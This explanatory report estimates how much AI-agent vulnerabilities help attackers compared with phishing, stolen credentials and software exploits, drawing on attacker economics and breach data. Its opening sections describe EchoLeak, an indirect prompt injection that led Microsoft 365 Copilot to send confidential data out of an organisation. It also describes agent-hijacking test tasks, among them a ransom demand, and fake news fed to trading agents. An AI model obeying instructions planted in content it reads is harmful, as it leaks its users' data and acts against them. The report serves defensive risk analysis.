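# How much does a vulnerability in an AI agent help attackers, compared with the methods they already have?

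## What does it mean to say that an agent vulnerability helps an attacker?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can act for its user as well as answer questions. It may search a mailbox, open web pages, send messages or run code. An agent vulnerability is a weakness that lets an outsider make someone else's agent act against that user's interest. Security researchers regularly report such weaknesses, often with high severity scores. But attackers already have other ways into the same organisations, so a new one helps them only if it lets them achieve more, or achieve the same with less effort or money.

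Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers an employee's question by first retrieving relevant material from the employer's mail, files and chats. In January 2025, researchers at the start-up Aim Security found that an outsider could exploit this by sending the employee a single email containing instructions for Copilot. Copilot would retrieve the email along with the legitimate material, follow the instructions and pass confidential data to the sender, without the employee clicking on anything. The researchers named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). Ravia (2025) writes in Aim's own account, *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, that as far as the team knew, no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented the attack. The trade news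 site Cybersecurity Dive listed chat histories, OneDrive documents, SharePoint content and Teams conversations among the data at risk. It also reported that Aim's co-founder, Adir Gruss, believed Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations exposed.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak critical, with a score of 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the company also said nobody had exploited the flaw in a real attack. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, quotes a spokesperson thanking Aim for a report that let Microsoft act "before our customers were impacted". Gruss also knew of no evidence that anyone had targeted a customer. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, by which they mean that the product was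 in commercial use.

The absence of known attacks is almost no evidence of whether attackers were interested in EchoLeak or how valuable it would have been to them. Aim held back its findings until Microsoft had finished the repair, about five months after the report, so a criminal would have had to discover the flaw independently to use it. Microsoft also runs Copilot on its own servers, where outsiders can check little of what happened. Ravia wrote of "incredible opportunities" for data theft and extortion. Judging that claim requires knowing what a thief could have got through Copilot but not by other means.

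### How the attack works, and what the score measures

EchoLeak uses indirect prompt injection, which means planting instructions in content that an agent will read, such as a web page, email or file, so that the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV to make the recruiter's AI system approve them. The model receives the recruiter's instructions and the applicant's text as one stream and predicts what comes next, and nothing inside it reliably distinguishes the instructions from the text it is meant to assess. For that reason, David C thinks developers may never remove the weakness entirely and should design systems on the assumption that someone will fool the model.

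The damage depends on what the fooled agent can access. One test task in *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a report by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has the agent send a harmless email to a stranger. Another has it email out the user's five largest files, delete the originals and send the user a ransom demand. The programmer Simon Willison (2025), commenting on Aim's report in a post of the same title, writes that data theft is possible when an agent has access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. By then, researchers had demonstrated such attacks in about a dozen products.

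The 9.3 comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a published method for rating a flaw from 0 to 10 based on its technical features. According to the EchoLeak entry in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), an attacker could exploit the flaw over the network with little difficulty, without an account on the victim's system and without any action by the user, and the loss of confidentiality would be high. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database gave the same flaw 7.5, which is "high" rather than "critical", because they judged that the damage would stay within the vulnerable component and that the attacker could not alter data. Microsoft had assumed that the effects would be wider and that the attacker could alter some data.

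Neither number reflects how many people would want to use the flaw or what they could do instead. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the database, says in *Vulnerability Metrics* that CVSS expresses severity and "is not a measure of risk". The database's analysts score only the innate features of a flaw, leaving out current threats and the circumstances of any particular organisation. If a vendor publishes no details, the analysts assume the worst and enter a 10.0, so a very high score can reflect a lack of information.

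The US cybersecurity agency CISA rates a vulnerability's "technical impact", which resembles CVSS severity, separately from its exploitation. Three days after EchoLeak became public, CISA rated its technical impact "total", judged that an attacker could automate the attack, and rated exploitation "none". CERT/CC's *Exploitation* defines "none" as no evidence of active exploitation and no public demonstration of how to carry out the attack. The rating describes the situation at the time and can change quickly.

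### What the attacker could do anyway

In 2025, an attacker could steal a company's email without using Copilot. One older method is phishing, in which the attacker sends messages that trick people into entering their password on a fake page or opening a malicious file. Another is credential theft, in which the attacker steals passwords or session tokens. A session token is data that a website stores in the browser after a login, and the site treats whoever presents it as the logged-in user. *Steal, Deal and Repeat* (2025), a report on the trade in stolen data by Europol, the EU's police agency, notes that these tokens often stay valid for a long time, even when the user isn't using the application.

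Criminals gather saved passwords and tokens in bulk with infostealers, malware that collects them from infected computers. They can also buy access from initial access brokers, who sell entry to hacked networks. Europol found brokers offering anything from a login for a remote service to an established back door into a corporate network. Brokers also watch for unpatched flaws in web servers, firewalls and other internet-facing equipment.

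An attacker who buys a working session token for an employee's Microsoft account may be able to read much of what EchoLeak would have exposed, and could even ask Copilot to search for it. EchoLeak would then help the attacker against that employee only if it were cheaper, easier or less likely to be detected.

### Marginal uplift

The marginal uplift of an agent vulnerability is the value of the attacker's best plan with the vulnerability minus the value of their best plan without it, which is the baseline. A plan's value is what the attacker expects to gain from it, in money or anything else they want, after accounting for the money, time and effort it takes and the chance of failing or getting caught.

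If phishing remains an attacker's best plan after the flaw appears, the uplift for that attacker is zero, however severe the flaw. The best plan without the flaw may also involve a different victim. A fraudster who cannot get into one firm will usually try another, so losing a single target may reduce the fraudster's gains very little. The uplift equals the full value of the attack only when every alternative is worthless. People tacitly assume this when they read a demonstration as a measure of danger.

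The difference should also be stated in absolute terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), discussing AI risks in general, says that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. By the same reasoning, a flaw that triples an attacker's chance of success from almost nothing may matter less than one that adds a few points to a method already in wide use. The paper also says the baseline must be clearly defined, which is difficult when flaws come in groups. Aim reported several chains of attack on Copilot, and Microsoft found further problems while repairing them. Another flaw that let outsiders extract information from Copilot followed in October 2025; STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists it with the same severity score of 9.3 and, again, as not exploited. Suppose an attacker knows two equally good routes to the same files. Closing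 only one doesn't hinder the attacker, so each has a marginal uplift of zero, although the two together might help a great deal. An estimate has to state which other agent flaws the baseline includes, or it will count one flaw after another as no help to attackers.

### When severity, gain and harm come apart

Marginal uplift can be measured as attacker gain, which is the attacker's extra profit or progress toward other aims, or as added harm, which is the losses to victims that would not otherwise have occurred. Neither can be inferred from the other or from the vulnerability's technical severity.

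*Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) studied AI agents that trade shares based on a news feed. Each false item of good news led an agent with about $20,000 of buying power to place orders worth $16,000 to $17,000. An attacker who bought beforehand and sold into this demand would make an estimated $10 per agent. Writing the item cost less than a cent, and the same item worked on every agent on the feed. With a thousand agents, the attacker would make about $10,000, while the owners would end up with at least $16 million in trades they never wanted. They would not lose that whole amount, because they would still hold the shares. But the campaign deepened the worst fall in a victim's account by up to 17 percentage points, and the harm to the owners could easily exceed the attacker's takings. A CVSS score covers confidentiality, integrity and availability, so it measures neither the attacker's profit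 nor the owners' financial harm.

An attacker can also gain without adding harm. A gang that already steals from a group of firms by phishing might switch to hijacking their agents because it takes less labour. The gang's profit goes up, but if it steals the same amounts from the same firms, added harm is zero, at least until it spends the saved hours on new victims. Defenders care mainly about added harm, but added harm usually depends on attacker gain, because people seldom take up a method that doesn't benefit them.

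### AI as the tool and AI as the weak point

In writing on AI risk, "uplift" usually means the help that an AI system gives to someone who misuses it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) calculates it as the risk with an AI assistant deployed minus the existing risk without it. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) divides uplift for cyberattacks into efficacy uplift (a higher chance that an attack succeeds), volume uplift (more attacks) and target uplift (larger or better-defended victims). These definitions treat the AI system as the attacker's tool, whereas in EchoLeak the vulnerable AI system belonged to the victim, and the attacker needed no AI, only an email account.

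The same subtraction applies in both senses, and the three kinds of uplift carry over reasonably well. A hijacked agent might make a break-in more likely to succeed, let one message work against thousands of mailboxes, or give access to a firm that had resisted every other method. This report is about AI as the weak point, but AI as the attacker's tool still matters because it changes the baseline. Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) reports that criminals have begun to use AI agents that carry out entire criminal workflows with little or no human involvement. If such systems make phishing cheaper and more convincing, the old methods improve and a given agent vulnerability adds less to them. The same systems could also reduce the work of finding and exploiting agent vulnerabilities, which would increase the uplift. Whether the net effect is more or less uplift is an empirical question, but either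 way, an estimate that uses 2023 phishing as its baseline is out of date.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns of another danger of a moving baseline. If developers compare each new model only with the models already available, every step can look small while total risk grows exponentially. The same error is possible with agent vulnerabilities, because a new flaw adds little when attackers already have plenty of other good options, but this doesn't mean victims are safe. Marginal uplift indicates what one flaw changes, and whether the overall level of loss is tolerable must be judged separately.

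### Whose best plan, against which target

How much a vulnerability adds to the methods an attacker already has depends on the attacker, since attackers differ in what they want and what they can already do. According to Europol, ransomware operators usually choose how to break in based on their skills and preferences. Some ransomware programmes let almost anyone sign up and use ready-made tools, while closed groups write their own malware and sometimes their own exploits.

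For a criminal who attacks people in bulk, the first obstacle is the work needed to develop a method before attacking anyone. Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot. That much work makes sense for such a criminal only if it leads to a great many victims, or if somebody else does it and sells the finished exploit. EchoLeak had features that suit mass use, notably that it needed only one email and that Copilot's default configuration was exposed. But the criminal must still turn the stolen documents into money. Extortion is one way to do that, and Europol observes that many ransomware victims are now more willing to pay to keep their data from being published than to get it unlocked.

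A criminal who targets one rich company can spend more per victim and may need the agent only to get past a single obstacle. A state intelligence service doesn't need to make a profit. It may put a high value on staying unnoticed, and Goldman reports that EchoLeak could make Copilot conceal where its instructions had come from. But state-linked groups already have the strongest methods of any attackers, so an agent vulnerability helps them only if it improves on those methods. Europol describes these groups, along with the most advanced access brokers, as using flaws unknown to the software's maker and breaking in through their targets' suppliers.

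The target's defences matter just as much. Suppose two firms use the same vulnerable assistant. If employees at the first reuse passwords and log in without a second check, an attacker can open a mailbox with a bought password, and the assistant's flaw adds almost nothing. The second firm requires physical security keys, stolen sessions there expire within hours, and its IT department patches promptly. An attacker can bypass all of this by emailing an assistant that is already logged in, so the uplift is large because the firm has spent money on conventional security. Defences around the agent, by contrast, reduce the uplift. David C passes on the rule that a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party has. An assistant built that way could still read a stranger's email but could not open the firm's confidential files while doing so, and a thief would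 again have to look for passwords.

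## Why do attackers leave most vulnerabilities unused?

Attackers ignore most of the software vulnerabilities they could use. *The Heavy Tails of Vulnerability Exploitation* (Allodi, 2015) analysed 75.7 million attacks that the security firm Symantec recorded between 2009 and 2012. The attacks used 374 vulnerabilities, fewer than 10% of which accounted for more than 90% of the attacks. *Underground Economics for Vulnerability Risk* (Allodi, 2018) cites an estimate that attackers exploit about 15% of publicly known vulnerabilities. Attackers make little use even of most zero-days, which are vulnerabilities they know about before the software's maker does. In another study that Allodi cites, two of 20 zero-days accounted for millions of attacks and the other 18 for only a few dozen.

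The best-developed explanation is economic. Researchers worked it out for ordinary software and online fraud, but it also helps judge which agent vulnerabilities criminals are likely to exploit.

### The average attack has to pay

Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that most internet users never face an attacker who keeps trying until something works. About two billion people were online when Herley wrote the paper, so even two million criminals would have had a thousand users each to choose from. Much thinking about computer security starts from a single persistent attacker and concludes that the defender has to block everything. Herley, who developed the economic argument partly with Dinei Florêncio, objects that this cannot describe the internet as a whole.

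A criminal who works for money has to satisfy a simple condition:

E{G} − C > 0

Here E{G} is the average gain from an attack, counting the attacks that fail, and C is the average cost, which includes finding suitable victims, breaking in and turning access into money. An attack can therefore work in a demonstration and still lose money as a business. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of guessing passwords from the names of people's dogs. This may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than the information is worth.

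Herley argues that attacks cost something even when a script can contact millions of people. If they were free, criminals would attack every target all the time, and spam would overwhelm all other traffic.

Attacks differ in how their cost grows with the number of targets. In a scalable attack, such as bulk phishing or a self-spreading virus, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the total cost. In a non-scalable attack, such as a phishing email based on research into one person, the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets. Scalable attacks reach far more people, but they are also conspicuous, so they alert defenders and attract rival criminals. An attacker who spends effort on each victim reaches few people. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, such an attacker can make up for this only by finding victims who are visibly worth much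 more than the average.

EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw, would have been partly scalable. An attacker could have sent the email to another thousand firms with almost no extra effort, but reading the stolen data, deciding what it was worth and extorting its owner could have taken hours per firm.

### Access is not yet money

Herley thinks people badly underestimate that last stage. Banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers once they discover them, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a "money mule", someone who accepts the transfer and sends the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Thieves can use each mule only once or twice, so the supply of mules limits the business more than the supply of passwords. That would explain why stolen bank logins sold for a tiny fraction of the account balances. Control of a computer was worth even less. Criminals paid about $100 to $180 for a thousand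 infected machines in rich countries, and the owners of a network that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 apparently earned $2.7 million from it.

These figures predate the growth of modern ransomware, and the argument is weaker today for attacks on companies. Bitcoin has made it easier to collect illicit payments, and an extortionist who threatens to publish a firm's files doesn't need a money mule to empty the firm's bank account. But someone still has to work out which files matter, negotiate, and launder the proceeds.

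### How common do good targets have to be?

Call a target viable if the attack both compromises it and turns it to profit, and let d be the target density, the share of the population that is viable. Each viable target yields a net gain of G. Every other target costs C and yields nothing. The average return from attacking everyone is then d·G − (1 − d)·C. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley rearranges this to show that attacking everyone pays only if

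d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of people are viable targets, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what an attack costs.

When the share of targets that are viable, d, is too low for indiscriminate attacks to be profitable, the criminal has to choose targets by signs an outsider can observe, such as their employer or job. Suppose a share T of attacks must succeed for the business to be profitable, and a sign is r times as common among viable targets as among the rest. By Bayes' theorem, when viable targets are rare, the chance that a target showing the sign is viable is roughly r × d. This chance has to be at least T, so r has to be at least T/d.

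In Herley's example, one target in 10,000 is viable and the criminal needs one attack in 20 to pay off. T/d is then 0.05 / 0.0001 = 500, so the sign must be 500 times as common among viable targets as among the others. A population of a million would have 100 viable targets. If half of those showed the sign, and one in a thousand of everyone else did, the criminal would find 50 viable targets and about 1,000 useless ones, which is close to the required rate.

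Such good signs are hard to find. Herley compares the criminal's problem with medical diagnosis, where decades of research on large numbers of known cases have produced the same ratio of about 14.5 for mammograms and 7.8 for deciding whether to remove an appendix. The criminal can learn only from their own past victims, who are few when the density is low.

Small changes in the density of viable targets can therefore have large effects. In one of Herley's calculations, the criminal can tell a viable target from a non-viable one 90% of the time, and a success earns nine times the cost of an attack. If the density drops from 10% to 1%, there are ten times fewer viable targets, but the most profitable strategy leaves about 24 times fewer victims. If those viable targets are also split into 20 groups that each need a different attack, the number of victims falls by a further factor of 17.

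### Target density for AI agents

For an agent vulnerability, the density is the product of several shares. Suppose that 20% of firms run the vulnerable agent and 25% of those let it read messages from strangers. In 10% of the firms that do both, the agent can reach something valuable and send it out, and the attacker could make money from 2% of that last group. The density is then 0.20 × 0.25 × 0.10 × 0.02, or one in 10,000, the same as in Herley's example. The numbers are invented, but they show that even a popular product can have very few profitable targets.

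An attacker may not have to find those targets in advance, though. Herley argues that Nigerian scammers tell an absurd story because it puts off everyone except the most gullible. The first email costs almost nothing, but the correspondence that follows takes a lot of work, so the scammers want replies only from people who are likely to pay. A hijacked agent could sort victims similarly, because only vulnerable agents with useful access would send anything back. About 2% of the firms left to choose from would then be viable, and the attacker would need signs only about 2.5 times as common among those firms as among the rest.

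So low density hinders an attack that works in bulk, like EchoLeak, much less than one that requires studying how a particular company has set up its agent. It becomes a serious obstacle again if firms connect their agents to such different tools that attackers need a separate malicious message for each group of firms. Bulk attacks also risk being discovered, and if the agent runs on its maker's servers, the maker can protect every customer with one fix.

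### The work-averse attacker

Criminals also pass over new flaws in software that millions of people use, which low density cannot explain. In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (2021), Allodi, Massacci and Williams propose that a criminal who already has a working exploit will not pay for another until the old one stops earning enough. Their model covers criminals who attack in bulk, often with tools they have bought or rented.

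Suppose the criminal's present exploits work on a share θ of N systems. As owners install patches, the number still vulnerable after time t falls to

N·θ·e^(−λt)

where λ is the rate of patching. The decline can be slow. Allodi and colleagues cite evidence that owners may take more than six months to patch 90% of vulnerable systems. If they took exactly six months, half the systems would still be open after about 55 days.

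Developing a new exploit has a fixed cost, which the criminal pays once, however many systems it is used on. In return, the criminal gains only the systems that the old exploits couldn't reach. If the new exploit raises the reachable share from θ₁ to θ₂, the criminal should wait as long as

(fixed cost) / (r·N) > δ/(λ + δ) × (θ₂ − θ₁)

where r is the revenue per system and δ measures how strongly the criminal prefers money now to money later. This is marginal uplift in another form. If the new exploit works on the same version of the same program as an existing one, θ₂ − θ₁ is zero and any cost at all is a reason to wait.

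The model predicts that mass attackers will use only one vulnerability per software version, mostly choose vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and be slow to adopt new ones. With ordinary discount rates, they should wait at least 100 to 400 days before adopting a new one.

To test this, Allodi and colleagues used Symantec records from more than a million computers, covering up to three years each. They compared pairs of successive attacks on similar machines and found that the second attack usually used the same vulnerability as the first. The second attack became more likely to use a new vulnerability than the old one only after about 800 days. Among pairs 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same vulnerability.

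Internet Explorer seemed to break the rule of one flaw per version, but only because of two flaws in version 7. The exploit for one was little more than a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other. The second exploit took almost no work to make, so under the model attackers had no reason to wait.

The paper also uses a regression on 2.3 million observations to relate the number of machines attacked to the delay between attacks and the features of the second vulnerability. The percentages below come from the version with all the controls for the victims' location and other characteristics.

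| Feature of the second attack | Predicted effect on machines attacked | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| One more year since the first attack | Fewer | About 9% fewer |
| Vulnerability is easy to exploit | Fewer | About 37% fewer |
| Vulnerability has a high impact | More | About 27% more |
| Impact is higher than that of the first vulnerability | Fewer | About 19% fewer |

Easy exploits go with fewer victims, and Allodi and colleagues reason that this is because a cheap exploit needs fewer victims to pay for itself. The regression is indirect evidence at best, because the data contain neither the attackers' costs nor their revenue. It accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the number of machines attacked, and two of the four signs flip in some versions without the controls.

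The data also don't show which attacks came from the same criminal. Symantec's products recorded only attacks for which the company had a signature, so the data probably overrepresent old exploits compared with new ones. The slow turnover is better established than the reason for it, because there are other possible explanations, which the authors acknowledge. Perhaps only a few people have the skill to write exploits, or criminals have trouble finding suppliers.

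Allodi's study of a Russian criminal market supports the idea that cost affects which vulnerabilities attackers use. Allodi gained access under a false identity and tracked 38 packages of exploits. Renting an exploit kit, a ready-made tool for attacking visitors to web pages, cost about $700 for three weeks on average, while a stand-alone exploit cost nearly $3,000. Doubling an exploit's price roughly halved the odds that criminals used it on a large scale. The market also helps criminals get around a high fixed cost, since one developer can recover it from many buyers.

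Two features of AI agents have opposite effects in the model. A vendor that repairs a hosted agent centrally makes λ very large, so an attacker may have little time to recover the cost of a new exploit. But a malicious instruction is ordinary text. If an attacker can get past a repair by rewording the instruction, the next exploit costs as little as the second one for Internet Explorer, and the attacker has no reason to leave new vulnerabilities unused.

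### Real attackers don't compute gradients

Research on machine learning has produced a similar puzzle. Since the 2010s, researchers have published thousands of papers on fooling AI models. Many of the attacks compute gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter the model's output, and use them to find a change that makes the model fail. This usually requires knowing how the model works internally. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues asked in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) whether criminals use such attacks.

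Apruzzese and colleagues found no such case in a public database of AI incidents. They then obtained data from a security company whose AI system detects phishing websites. In July 2022 alone, the system gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. When the researchers examined these pages by hand, most looked unlike anything in the system's training data. In a smaller sample, they found evasion tricks that criminals had known for decades.

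Researchers often measure the cost of an attack by the number of queries to the model. In a contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but was the last to submit its solution, whereas the third-placed team used 608 and was the first. Both relied on their own expertise. For a criminal, the third-placed team's attack might have been cheaper, because human time costs money too. Yet of the 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues found at leading security conferences, only three gave any cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

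The authors said they couldn't prove this yet, and an absence of known cases is weak evidence when victims may not notice or report an attack. Still, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues similarly that, against systems that detect network intrusions, simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical for attackers.

This record suggests that attackers prefer the easiest technique that works. It doesn't show that criminals will have little interest in AI vulnerabilities generally, as some people argue. Indirect prompt injection can be as simple as writing a persuasive sentence in an email, so it is much closer to old-fashioned phishing than to computing gradients.

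### Attackers who don't need a profit

Herley limits the argument to financial crime. An intelligence service that wants one ministry's files doesn't care that 9,999 other organisations have nothing it wants, and it can spend more on the operation than a thief could earn from it. Allodi likewise limits the market findings to untargeted attacks, because a targeted attacker picks exploits to suit the victim. A flaw's rarity in mass attacks is therefore weak evidence that states aren't using it.

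States face different limits. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* quotes an expert who thinks states are generally short of intelligence about their targets, not technical ability. Using a technique also exposes it, and a state can lose its sources if an operation fails. An agent that can search a target's mail might supply some of the missing intelligence, but if it logs every action, those logs could also reveal the operation.

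### What if AI makes attacks cheaper?

The economic argument depends on costs, and AI is changing them. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a model close to Herley's:

value = (profit per exploit × number of victims) − (cost of finding the vulnerability and developing the exploit)

Criminals have concentrated on popular software because an application with 10,000 users costs less to attack than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times less. They have also used crude methods of making money, such as encrypting every victim's files, because tailoring the crime to each victim took too much work. Carlini and colleagues argue that language models could make it worthwhile to attack less popular software and to tailor the crime to each victim.

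Researchers used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to search for vulnerabilities in 200 Chrome extensions, each with fewer than 1,000 users. The model flagged 54 possible vulnerabilities, of which 19 were real and three were high-severity. The run cost $270, and people had to check the results. The researchers judged that this was still too expensive for a criminal, given how few users each extension had.

Other experiments examined what attackers could do after a break-in. In half a million emails from the energy company Enron, a language model found over 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, with fewer false alarms. The search cost $60 to $100 with the model and $1.50 with the conventional tool. A stronger model, given each employee's correspondence, worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague, which a blackmailer could use. Searching the whole collection this way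 would have cost several thousand dollars.

In a simulated attack on a bank's website, a model navigated the menus and filled in a $500 transfer at a cost of about $3. At a lower cost per target, an attacker can profit even if fewer targets are viable. Suppose a viable victim yields $400 before costs. If each target takes $100 of human labor, attacking everyone is profitable only if more than 25% are viable. At $3 each, the threshold is 0.75%. But the real bank asks for a second confirmation before sending money to a new recipient, so the experiment didn't show that a thief could have taken the $500.

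Carlini and colleagues' May 2025 judgment that language models were worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws is out of date. In 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS*, the model also turned a known Linux flaw into a working attack in under a day for less than $2,000, work that had typically taken skilled people days or weeks. In a later test on recently patched flaws, Mythos produced its first working demonstration against the core of Windows within 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026).

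These results undermine the prediction that attackers will be slow to adopt new flaws, at least for criminals who can get an AI model that capable. The fixed cost in the work-averse model has fallen sharply. Failed attempts have also become cheaper, so an attacker can afford a method that almost always fails. Vauda notes in *Failure got cheap* that Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system over about 1,000 runs that together cost under $20,000, or roughly $20 a run.

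*Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Collier, Hughes and Thomas, March 2026) studied early criminal use of AI coding tools. According to net.wars' *The Sutton effect*, it found little change in the cybercrime business so far. But the paper came out a month before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Cheaper exploits may also shift the bottleneck to other parts of an attack. The Golden Gate Institute notes that if AI automates one step, criminals may run short of targets or of people to launder money. One of its experts describes how ransomware gangs rushed to use a cheap new exploit and ran out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks. That is much faster than the turnover in Symantec's old data, and suggests a flaw can do a lot of damage even if attackers use it only briefly.

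Lower fixed costs would make it worthwhile to exploit vulnerabilities in agents that only a few companies use. Cheap AI analysis of stolen files might matter even more, because an attack like EchoLeak could produce far more documents than a gang could read. But a thief who steals the same files with a bought password can use the same AI, so cheap analysis makes both methods more valuable.

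## What do phishing, stolen credentials and ordinary software flaws already offer?

Each year the US telecoms company Verizon gathers records of security incidents from almost a hundred organisations, including forensic firms, police forces and insurers, and analyses how the attackers got in. Its *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. The report counts an incident as a breach only if data is confirmed to have reached someone unauthorised.

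Attackers began 31% of the breaches by exploiting a software flaw, 16% by phishing and 13% by using stolen credentials. Another 6% began with pretexting, in which the attacker deceives the victim in a live exchange, often a phone call. These percentages leave out breaches that employees caused by mistake or by misusing their own access.

A year earlier, stolen credentials led software flaws by 22% to 20%. The order reversed partly because Verizon now tracks pretexting, which often ends with the victim giving up a password, as a first step. Without this new category, credential abuse would have been 16%.

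The sample has also changed since the previous edition, which drew on 12,195 breaches, according to ASIS International. Verizon has added contributors and collected more data in bulk from large, publicly known extortion and espionage campaigns. A campaign that uses one flaw against many organisations counts as many breaches, so this kind of data could raise the share of breaches that involve software flaws even if most attackers' habits stayed the same. The data also lean towards North America, which had 12,371 incidents, compared with 8,245 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, according to Computer Weekly.

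The 13% figure understates how useful stolen passwords are to attackers because it covers only the first step of a breach. Attackers used stolen credentials at some stage in 39% of breaches, more than any other method in Verizon's comparison.

Microsoft (2026), in its *Digital Defense Report* for July 2025 to June 2026, puts more emphasis on attacks that deceive people. It describes people as a heavily exploited way in, through phishing, impersonation and "ClickFix" pages, which pose as a routine check that the visitor is human and persuade them to run a command that installs malware. In the previous year's edition, Microsoft's incident responders found that 28% of breaches began with phishing or other social engineering, 18% with unpatched web systems and 12% with exposed remote services. Verizon's ranking is different, although the two periods overlap by eight months. The firms that call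 in Microsoft's responders are probably not typical of the firms in Verizon's data.

The order also varies by industry. Attackers first got in through software flaws in 38% of breaches in manufacturing but only 20% in healthcare, according to Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Executive Summary* (2026). An estimate of what an agent vulnerability adds should therefore start from figures for the industry where the agent is used rather than the global average.

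### Costs, success rates and yields

The table shows what an attacker can expect from each method. The percentages and account prices come from Verizon, and the cost of a software exploit is the figure reported for Claude Mythos Preview's work on a known Linux flaw.

| Method | Cost to the attacker | How often it works | What it yields | What blocks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email phishing | Very little per extra message; criminals can rent a ready-made service | 1.4% of recipients click in the median simulated campaign | Passwords, session tokens or an infected computer | Mail filters; logins that a fake page cannot capture |
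| Pretexting and other phone-based deception | For a live call, a person's time | About 2% in the median simulated campaign | A password reset, or remote control of a computer | Strict rules for help desks and payments |
| Stolen credentials | About $700 for an ordinary account, $1,300 for an administrator's | 37% of organisations in one sample had a cloud administrator account with no second login check | Whatever the account can open | A second login check; short sessions |
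| Software flaw | Under $2,000 for one exploit, with AI | 35% of known exploited flaws are still open four weeks after detection | A foothold on a server, often followed by ransomware | Fast patching; fewer systems exposed to the internet |

None of these success figures covers a whole attack. For example, the credentials figure measures how often one defence is missing rather than how often attackers get in.

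A phisher needs only one employee to fall for a message, so even a 1.4% click rate can be enough. If 200 employees receive the message and each has an independent 1.4% chance of clicking, the chance of at least one click is 1 − 0.986²⁰⁰, or about 94%. A real campaign gets fewer clicks, since companies normally let simulated messages through their filters. After clicking, the employee must still enter a password or run a malicious file, and any stolen login must work.

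A second login check can stop the attack at that last point. The strongest kind uses a passkey or a physical security key, which responds only to the genuine website, so a fake page has nothing to pass on. According to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), multifactor authentication can block over 99% of identity-based attacks. But that percentage covers all such attacks, including enormous numbers of automated password guesses. An attacker who phones the help desk and persuades staff to reset the login probably succeeds much more often than one time in a hundred.

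Verizon describes a common version of this deception, in which attackers sign an employee up for so much junk mail that the inbox becomes unusable. They then contact the employee on Microsoft Teams, claim to be from the IT department and offer to fix the problem if the employee shares control of the computer. Security software has no malicious code to detect, and the company has often approved the remote-control tool. Verizon's figure of about 2% for phone-based methods is weak evidence of how well a patient caller does, because it comes from only 35 simulated campaigns, compared with 8,395 for email, and covers text messages as well as calls.

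### What bought access is worth

The account prices in the table, which come from offers by initial access brokers, limit one kind of uplift. If a broker offers an ordinary account at a firm for $700, an agent vulnerability that gives a criminal the same access saves at most $700 and the effort of buying the account.

That is a small sum compared with what attackers can make. In Verizon's data, the median ransom in 2025 was $139,875, and 69% of victims did not pay. If every paying victim paid the median, a ransomware gang would collect about $43,000 per victim.

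The average per victim could be lower. Verizon also compared the victims that gangs had named publicly with payments into the gangs' cryptocurrency wallets. For the median gang, only about 9% of named victims appeared to have paid, which would reduce the average to about $12,600. Verizon suspects that gangs invent some victims, and victims who pay quickly may never be named, so the true rate is probably higher. Even the lower average is 18 times the price of the account, so a free way into the same network would add little to a gang's profit per victim.

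The ceiling applies only where someone is selling access to the target. Verizon's prices come from fewer than 1,500 offers, and a spy who needs access to one particular ministry may find none for sale. Prices also depend on how much work the buyer still has to do. An administrator's account costs nearly twice as much as an ordinary one because the buyer doesn't have to gain further privileges inside the network.

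Stolen passwords are plentiful. Among the ransomware victims that Verizon studied, 73% had suffered a leak of credentials within the year, and half of those had suffered one in the 95 days before the gang named them. This timing is weak evidence that the leaks led to the attacks, because a small organisation in this data typically had seven leaks a year. At that rate, about five out of six 95-day periods would contain at least one leak even if leaks happened at random. But that many leaks would still give a criminal looking for a password to a given firm several chances a year to find one.

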